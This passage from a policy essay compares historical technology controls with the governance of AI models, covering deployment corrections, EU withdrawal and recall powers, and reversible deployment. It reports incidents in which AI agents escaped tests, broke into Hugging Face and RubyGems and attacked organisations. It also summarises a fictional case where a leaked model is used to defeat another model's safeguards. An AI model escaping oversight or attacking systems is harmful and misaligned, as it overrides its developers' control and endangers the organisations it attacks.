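Legal services then became more convenient for most listeners than the old copies, which stayed on people's hard disks. Apple's iTunes shop opened in 2003 and sold songs for 99 cents each. Spotify, which launched in 2008, gave people nearly all the music they wanted for a monthly fee, or free with advertisements. Worldwide recorded-music revenue, not adjusted for inflation, passed its 1999 level in the early 2020s, and most of it now comes from streaming.

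The lawsuits may have helped by making piracy riskier and by giving investors a reason to pay for licences. It is hard to tell how much, because cheap mobile internet arrived at about the same time. But the industry's revenue kept falling through the years of mass lawsuits and recovered only after streaming spread.

### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies could generally export only products whose keys were at most 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using a few hundred of the university's computers. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values, so the same computers could never have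 found one.

The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996. Supporters printed the program's source code in books, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages back into computers. Courts began to treat source code as protected speech, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the export restrictions on encryption.

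While the rules lasted, large firms such as Netscape obeyed them and sold a weaker version of their software abroad. This left millions of ordinary users with worse protection, while people who cared enough to look for strong encryption could still find it, which is roughly the opposite of what a government worried about criminals would want.

The weakened products were themselves hard to withdraw. In 2015, fifteen years after the government had largely given up the policy, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

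### The cases side by side

The historical entries in this table describe roughly the period when governments or companies tried to control each technology. The three AI entries describe the situation in late 2026.

| Technology | Cost of another copy | Suppliers | Substitutes | Visibility of harm | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Needs a chemical plant | Few large producers | Good for most uses within years | High once satellites mapped the ozone hole | High for gases that escape |
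| Leaded petrol | Needs a refinery and the additive | Few additive makers, many refineries | Good, but cars and pumps had to change | Low until blood tests became common | High: anyone can test a sample |
| Recombinant DNA | Needs a laboratory and trained staff | Many laboratories, few funders | Weakened bacteria, safer experiments | None seen; the harm was hypothetical | Low outside funded laboratories |
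| Nuclear weapons | Billions of dollars and scarce material | Very few | Partial: alliances and ordinary weapons | Extreme after Hiroshima | Fairly high for materials and tests |
| Shared music files | Almost nothing | Millions of users | Poor at first, then excellent | Clear to record companies, not to listeners | High on public networks, low for private copies |
| Strong encryption | Almost nothing | Many programmers in many countries | Poor: weaker encryption | Low, since it hides messages | Low |
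| Hosted models | High for outsiders, who do not have the weights | A few leading providers | Good: other hosted or open-weight models | Varies with the harm | Fairly high if the provider shares its records |
| Open-weight models | Almost nothing | Few original developers, then anyone with a copy | Good: other downloadable models | Varies with the harm | Very low on private computers |
| Chip-dependent frontier training | Over $1 billion for a leading model | Few developers and even fewer makers of advanced chips | Partial: smaller or distilled models | Low before release | Medium: data centres are large, but their purpose is hard to see |

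A hosted model is like Napster's index in that one company controls it, a court can order that company to stop, and users will probably look for a replacement. But the provider of a hosted model has more control than Napster had, because Napster's users already held the songs. The replacement may also be worse. After Napster closed, people could get the same recordings from Kazaa, whereas someone who loses the best hosted model has to use a rival service or an open-weight model that is several months behind.

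Open-weight models resemble music files and encryption software once people have copied them, but they are much harder to create. Any competent programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, so stopping one author would have achieved little, whereas only a handful of organisations can train a leading model. Before a model is first published, it is therefore closer to enriched uranium, which few can produce. Within minutes of publication, people can copy it as easily as a song. Penn's comparison with free spreadsheet programs applies only to this later stage.

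Frontier training looks most like the technologies that governments have controlled, since it needs scarce equipment from a few suppliers. This likeness may fade because the cost of training a model to a given level falls every year, so more organisations can afford it, whereas enriching uranium is still difficult eighty years after Hiroshima. Controls on chips can therefore delay the spread of a particular ability, but preventing it would require ever wider controls.

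Developers can train a new model on an existing model's answers to a few million questions. This process, called distillation, also has no good equivalent among the six cases, including the bomb.

### How far the analogies can be trusted

Maas searched for cases of restraint, so his list cannot be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. If all 160 cases were genuine, the success rate would be 16 per cent with 1,000 attempts to restrain a technology, but 1.6 per cent with 10,000. Nobody knows how many attempts there have been, or even how to count them.

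The list could also be too short. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that nobody built. Some cases left no public record. He is probably right, but the less evidence survives, the harder it is to tell whether a forgotten invention was a workable idea that people wisely declined or a bad one that would have failed anyway.

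Electric cars illustrate the difficulty. They were about as common as petrol cars in the United States in the early 1900s. Maas attributes their decline to culture, saying that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. A critic of his essay finds this very implausible and thinks batteries could not compete with petrol engines until recently. Another reader replied that the two explanations overlap, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and needed no hand crank.

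The economist Matt Clancy makes the more general argument that a technology can gain an early lead by accident and keep it because success attracts more success. That may partly explain why petrol cars prevailed over electric ones. But if drivers chose petrol mainly because it took them further, they were not restraining electric cars, and neither were Londoners when the battery taxis in Morrison's example went out of service. Such cases are little evidence of whether people can give up a tool that works well and keeps improving.

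The six cases here have a similar weakness, because people remember them for how they turned out. The table compares only six technologies on five features, so several explanations fit the same outcomes. For example, CFCs had few producers, good substitutes, a visible harm and an easy test all at once, so we can't tell from that case which of these mattered most.

The nuclear comparison needs particular care because it is so common in debates about AI. Hatz lists several differences that scholars have identified. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is harder to monitor than uranium. The bombing of Hiroshima also gave governments a shared idea of the nuclear danger, but they have no such shared idea about AI.

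Some scholars hope governments can control chips the way they control uranium. Hatz notes that even supporters of this idea accept that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that publishing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A government that tracked every chip could still miss copies of those weights. Korzekwa adds that a nuclear power station under construction is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine.

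Hatz nevertheless thinks the comparison is useful, because differences can be as informative as similarities. The Baruch Plan's failure is a warning against any AI treaty that would lock in one country's lead. Soviet spies stole secrets from the American bomb project despite its tight security, so a plan that depends on keeping a discovery from rivals for years is risky. Hatz also values the comparison because it makes bold proposals respectable. That seems a weaker benefit. Governments once discussed international control and then rejected it, which is a reason to consider the idea but not evidence that it would work.

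### Which lessons survive

The evidence supports a weaker form of the common view that control works best where supply is concentrated and substitutes exist. Both conditions held for CFCs, which were withdrawn quickly by historical standards, and for leaded petrol, which took most of a century to withdraw. CFCs probably went faster because their harm became visible at a dramatic moment and their largest producers came to see a market for the replacements, whereas makers of the lead additive mostly had a product to lose.

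Some of the evidence does not fit this view. Thousands of biologists could have ignored the 1974 letter, but almost all seem to have complied. Most governments that considered the bomb went without it, even though few had a full substitute. In the three cases that AI Impacts investigated, norms and regulators mattered more than the number of suppliers. So a government that wants to restrain a technology doesn't always need a bottleneck, although having one helps.

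The evidence is mixed for the second common lesson, that societies manage easily copied goods through licensing and better legal alternatives. Music supports it well, but encryption contradicts it, because the American government neither used licensing to steer strong encryption into safe channels nor offered a better alternative, and in the end mostly gave up trying to control it. The two collections include so few easily copied goods that the lesson rests on one success and one failure, and saying that it mostly holds would be a strong claim.

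The lesson from music also depends on what users want. Most people who used Napster wanted songs and didn't mind paying a little if it was easy. The novelist in the earlier example could benefit from a similar arrangement, in which AI companies pay authors and their customers get a better product. Record companies have already begun to license some AI music generators. But a fraudster who clones voices has no use for a licensed alternative, because he wants the tool to commit fraud.

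He thinks a closer comparison is with child abuse images, which are also files that cost nothing to copy. Most countries ban possessing them, and websites use lists of known files to find and delete them. Nobody expects this to remove every copy, and hardly anyone thinks the surviving copies are a reason to repeal the bans.

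## Rules that keep a deployment reversible

A ban on possession deals with copies that have already spread. Other rules take effect earlier and keep a deployment reversible. They can help with all six things one might want to undo except published know-how.

| Rule | What it helps to undo | When it must be in place | Main cost | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of dangerous abilities | Other people's copies, by preventing them | Before outsiders have the weights | Testing and delay | Developers of open-weight models |
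| Staged access | Other people's copies, outputs and habits, by keeping them few | Before each wider release | Users wait | Researchers who want the weights |
| Training-data records | The influence of particular data | Before training starts | Storage and legal exposure | Developers who expect lawsuits |
| Rollback and shutdown plans | The developer's own service | Before customers depend on it | Monitoring and lost sales | Customers who fear losing access |
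| Withdrawal and recall powers | Further supply, and copies whose holders someone can find | Before the harm occurs | Skilled regulators | Providers |
| Time-limited approval | Habits | When an organisation adopts the tool | Repeated reviews | Suppliers who want long contracts |
| Terms for changing supplier | Dependence on one company | Before the contract is signed | A higher price | Suppliers |
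| Staff or systems in reserve | Lost skills | Before experienced staff leave | Wages | Managers who expected savings |

### Before release

In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission when it knows that it is building one of the most advanced models. The Commission explains that the developer must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models, for example to public health or security. These duties cover a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", the Commission said in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). But the developer doesn't need permission to release the model.

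China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The rules cover services and hardly affect the publication of model weights, which the export controls drafted in October 2026 would license automatically.

In the US Congress, comparable rules are still proposals. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Companies would face penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation. A violation lasting a full year would cost a company up to about $91 million, less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure on an average day that summer.

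In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) doubt that anyone can properly judge a general-purpose model before release. A company can test an applicant-screening program on past applicants whose results it already knows. A chatbot has no single task, so evaluators mostly give it exam-style questions that only loosely resemble its real work. The chatbot's behaviour also changes with the instructions and fine-tuning that customers add. Wang and Barocas would therefore regulate uses and their effects.

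This objection is strong when the goal is to certify a chatbot as safe for schools. It is weaker against a narrow test of whether a model can break into a company's network, because evaluators can build a network and watch the model try.

Even a good test can go out of date, because the model may later become more capable. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that people may add capabilities to the same model, for instance by connecting it to other software. Review therefore matters most before publication, because the developer can do little about newly discovered capabilities afterwards.

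Staged access lets a developer learn from a small group of users before admitting a larger one. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version in February and ending with the full model in November, after it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University graduates had already published a replica of the full model in August, so the staged release delayed public access to a model of that size by only about six months. OpenAI could not have recalled even the smallest version once it was published, though it could have ended a hosted trial at any stage.

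Records of training data are useful only if the developer starts keeping them before training. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the data they used, and Soares reports that the Commission has pressed providers that had not published one. A summary might show that a model learned from a certain collection of books. To remove one novel by replaying the training run, the company would also need a detailed log of the run and saved weights. The novelist's lawyer would ask to see such a log, so developers are unlikely to keep one unless the law requires it.

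### Plans for limiting or stopping a hosted model

O'Brien and colleagues call the limits a provider can impose after release "deployment corrections." They sort them into five kinds: barring certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing abilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. A provider can combine these. It might, for example, stop a model from browsing the web but still let it answer questions.

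One of their invented cases shows why a partial limit can be enough. A company greatly raises the number of requests customers can send its model each hour. Users then find that programs that call the model repeatedly can now work for long periods without a person. Some use these programs to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers on a list it has already prepared, such as emergency services, and spends several months tracing the attackers before it raises the limit again.

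In the other case, the weights of a powerful model leak, and people use the model to write instructions that defeat the safeguards of a rival's hosted model. The rival considers limiting the service to trusted customers, but concludes that attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so it shuts the service down for everyone. The case is fictional, but the reasoning is plausible. A model that nobody can recall may make other models more dangerous, and then only the hosted service can be switched off, even though it had been working well.

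The provider has to do most of the work before any emergency. It must decide what will trigger a limit, who can order it, and what customers will use instead, and its contracts must allow it to impose the limit. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that the provider must log and monitor the model's use continuously, since it may otherwise miss a trigger.

Providers also have reasons not to withdraw a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once other businesses depend on a model, particularly if a competitor keeps a similar one running. They suggest common industry standards and regulation, so that cautious companies don't lose customers to less careful competitors.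 They leave open-weight models out of their report and call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models.

Some of these ideas are now in the Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. According to Soares, their commitments include reassessing risks after a serious incident, reporting cyber incidents, and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a signatory must also decide who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who checks that the arrangements work. It must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

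These commitments don't promise a shutdown at a stated level of danger, and a company can fail to meet them. Soares says that OpenAI did not file a report required by the AI Act after its models escaped a test in May 2026 and reached RubyGems, a site that distributes software. In 2025, Reuel and colleagues still listed deployment corrections among the open problems of AI governance.

### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

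The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the AI Act, distinguishes withdrawal from recall much as product law does. Withdrawal aims to stop a system "in the supply chain" from reaching the market. Recall aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service, or disable it. The amended *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu keeps both definitions.

A measure counts as a recall because of its aim, so the developer of an open-weight model might satisfy the definition by asking everyone to delete the file, even if few people did. The definition also covers only systems "made available to deployers". The school in the earlier example is a deployer, but the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist with the same file on a home computer. Both definitions refer to AI systems, meaning working products such as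 a chatbot, and not to the models inside them.

The European Commission's *Article 93*, which has applied since 2 August 2026, gives the Commission power over the models themselves. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may talk to the provider first, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The article includes no method for recalling a model whose weights are already on other people's computers.

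Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 93 unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, further powers over systems that a company builds on its own model. With some exceptions, the office can now order a company to withdraw or recall such a system, after notifying the national authority concerned. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover for each day the company disobeys. ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own models, is an example. The definitions of withdrawal and recall fit such a product well because the company can disable it in every school and office in the EU at once.

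Since 2 December 2026, the regulation has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider intended this or failed to take reasonable precautions. When users get round the precautions, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the regulation gives "open-source releases" as an example. This is fair, but it could reward developers for publishing the weights unless regulators expect stronger precautions before release.

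### How far the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills reports that more than 30 companies received them. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the news site Euractiv that the requests covered security, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

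Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). His statement followed incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations.

In October the Commission sent both companies questions about these incidents, and later asked for more details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to take every available step, up to removal from the market. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations might open in December or January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests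 for information". By then there was no public sign that it had asked anyone to withdraw or recall a model.

A recall may not have helped in these incidents, because they happened during testing and a company can't withdraw a model it hasn't yet put on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts disagree on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

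Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin sees market restrictions as one of the Act's strongest tools, but told Soares that a provider could respond to a restriction by saying it had switched to a different model. He suggests that regulators could instead require a company to keep its models off the internet until it has fixed the safety problem. That requirement would also apply to the company's next model.

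The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office needs people who can test a model to decide whether it is dangerous enough to recall, as well as a few lawyers to write the order.

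### Ways out for the organisations that use AI

A time-limited approval ends unless somebody renews it. Under such a limit, someone has to make the case for keeping a school's chatbot, which would otherwise stay until someone made the case for dropping it. The EU approves the active ingredients of pesticides this way, at first for ten years at most. Such limits weaken when an approval is extended because its review is late. In 2022, when the review of the weedkiller glyphosate ran late, the Commission extended the approval by a year so that the reviewers could finish.

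The period has to be shorter than the old method takes to disappear. For the school's reading course, ten years would probably be too long and two might be about right. A period shorter than that would mean more paperwork and less to learn from each review.

To make changing supplier easier, the school could insist on a contract that lets it take its records and requires several months' notice before the supplier retires a model. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to move to another provider with their data. A new model may still behave differently from the old one, so the school should also keep a few hundred past questions with good answers and test any replacement on them before it switches.

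These terms conflict with what O'Brien and colleagues want from contracts. A provider that discovers a dangerous flaw needs to limit its model at once, while a customer wants time to prepare. A contract could require long notice when a provider retires a model for business reasons and none in an emergency, provided that it names a simpler system or a group of people to take over.

### A benefits office with two kinds of model

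Suppose a benefits office in an EU country receives 2,000 applications a week. It used to have 100 caseworkers who each handled 20. Now a model drafts the decisions, and the office keeps 30 caseworkers to check them.

If the model stops, those 30 people can handle 600 applications a week by hand, and the backlog grows by 1,400 a week. If hiring and training replacements takes six months, about 36,000 people will be left waiting. The office does not need to keep all 70 former colleagues in reserve, though. If a quarter of the applications are urgent, for instance because a family can't pay its rent, that makes 500 a week. The remaining staff can handle those, but only if they still know how to decide a case without the model. To keep that skill, each of them should decide a few cases by hand every week, which slows the office down a little.

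What else could go wrong depends on whether the office uses a hosted model or runs an open-weight model on its own servers:

| Event | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone discovers a dangerous flaw | The provider can limit the model the same day | The office has to hear about it, then install and test another version |
| The developer retires the model | The office has to move, perhaps at short notice | The office can keep using its copy |
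| A foreign government blocks access | Work stops | Work continues |
| A claimant appeals against last year's decision | The office may be unable to run the old version again | The office can do so if it kept the file and settings |
| The office wants to stop | It stops sending requests | It switches the model off |
| The Commission obtains a recall | The provider can disable the model | The office has to switch off its own copy |

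An office that depended on one of the two models Anthropic withdrew after the US order of June 2026 would have lost access to it for eighteen days and built up a backlog of 3,600 applications, while an office using an open-weight model would have had no interruption.

The provider of a hosted model can protect the public by switching the model off for everyone if it turns out to be dangerous, even if some customers would rather carry on. An office with its own copy can stop only its own use, but it can protect itself from the provider's changes by going back to an earlier version when an update makes decisions worse. Which kind of control matters more depends on the danger. For a program that drafts letters about housing benefit, the office probably gains more from keeping a version it has tested. For a model that could attack hospital computers, the public gains more if the provider can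 switch it off everywhere.

The office has to plan its own way out when it adopts the model, because EU law will not provide one soon. The AI Act treats systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk, and will require a way for staff to stop them. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these duties to December 2027. For systems already in use by then, public bodies have until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. The experienced caseworkers could leave before that deadline.

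From December 2027, certain organisations must also assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before they start using it. Uuk reports that the Commission is testing a template for this assessment. The template could easily include a question about who would do the work if the system stopped.

### Whether the rules favour large companies

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control over who can use their models. A critic could object that this means keeping models closed, which would leave a few large companies in charge of a tool that everyone needs. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection to licensing. A provider that can cut off access can also use that power against a customer who criticises the company, and a government can order the provider to use it against people the government dislikes.

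Safety reviews are also a bigger financial burden for small developers. A $5 million review would add less than half a per cent to the $1.3 billion computing cost of a leading model, but it would cost about twice as much as the computing for a $2.4 million model.

The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers. The EU applies its duties on systemic risk only to the most advanced models, and the July amendments reduced the maximum fines for some mid-sized companies. But any exemption needs a threshold, and Wang and Barocas warn that measures such as training compute are poor guides to harm. A cheap model distilled from a leading one might do nearly as much damage and still be exempt.

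Not all of these rules favor large companies. Time limits and the right to change supplier help newcomers because they give customers regular chances to leave. Reserve staff make it harder for a supplier to raise its price once the customer depends on it. An office can meet all three conditions with an open-weight model, perhaps more easily than with a closed one.

The objection is strongest against review and staged access, which can delay publication for as long as the reviewer likes. A company that earns money from its hosted model may also have a financial motive to call the weights too dangerous to publish. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by publishing the review criteria, allowing appeals and setting a deadline for the reviewer. They could also limit review to models capable of serious harm that no downloadable model can already cause. Most small developers could then publish without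 review, because their models would rarely be the first capable of such harm.
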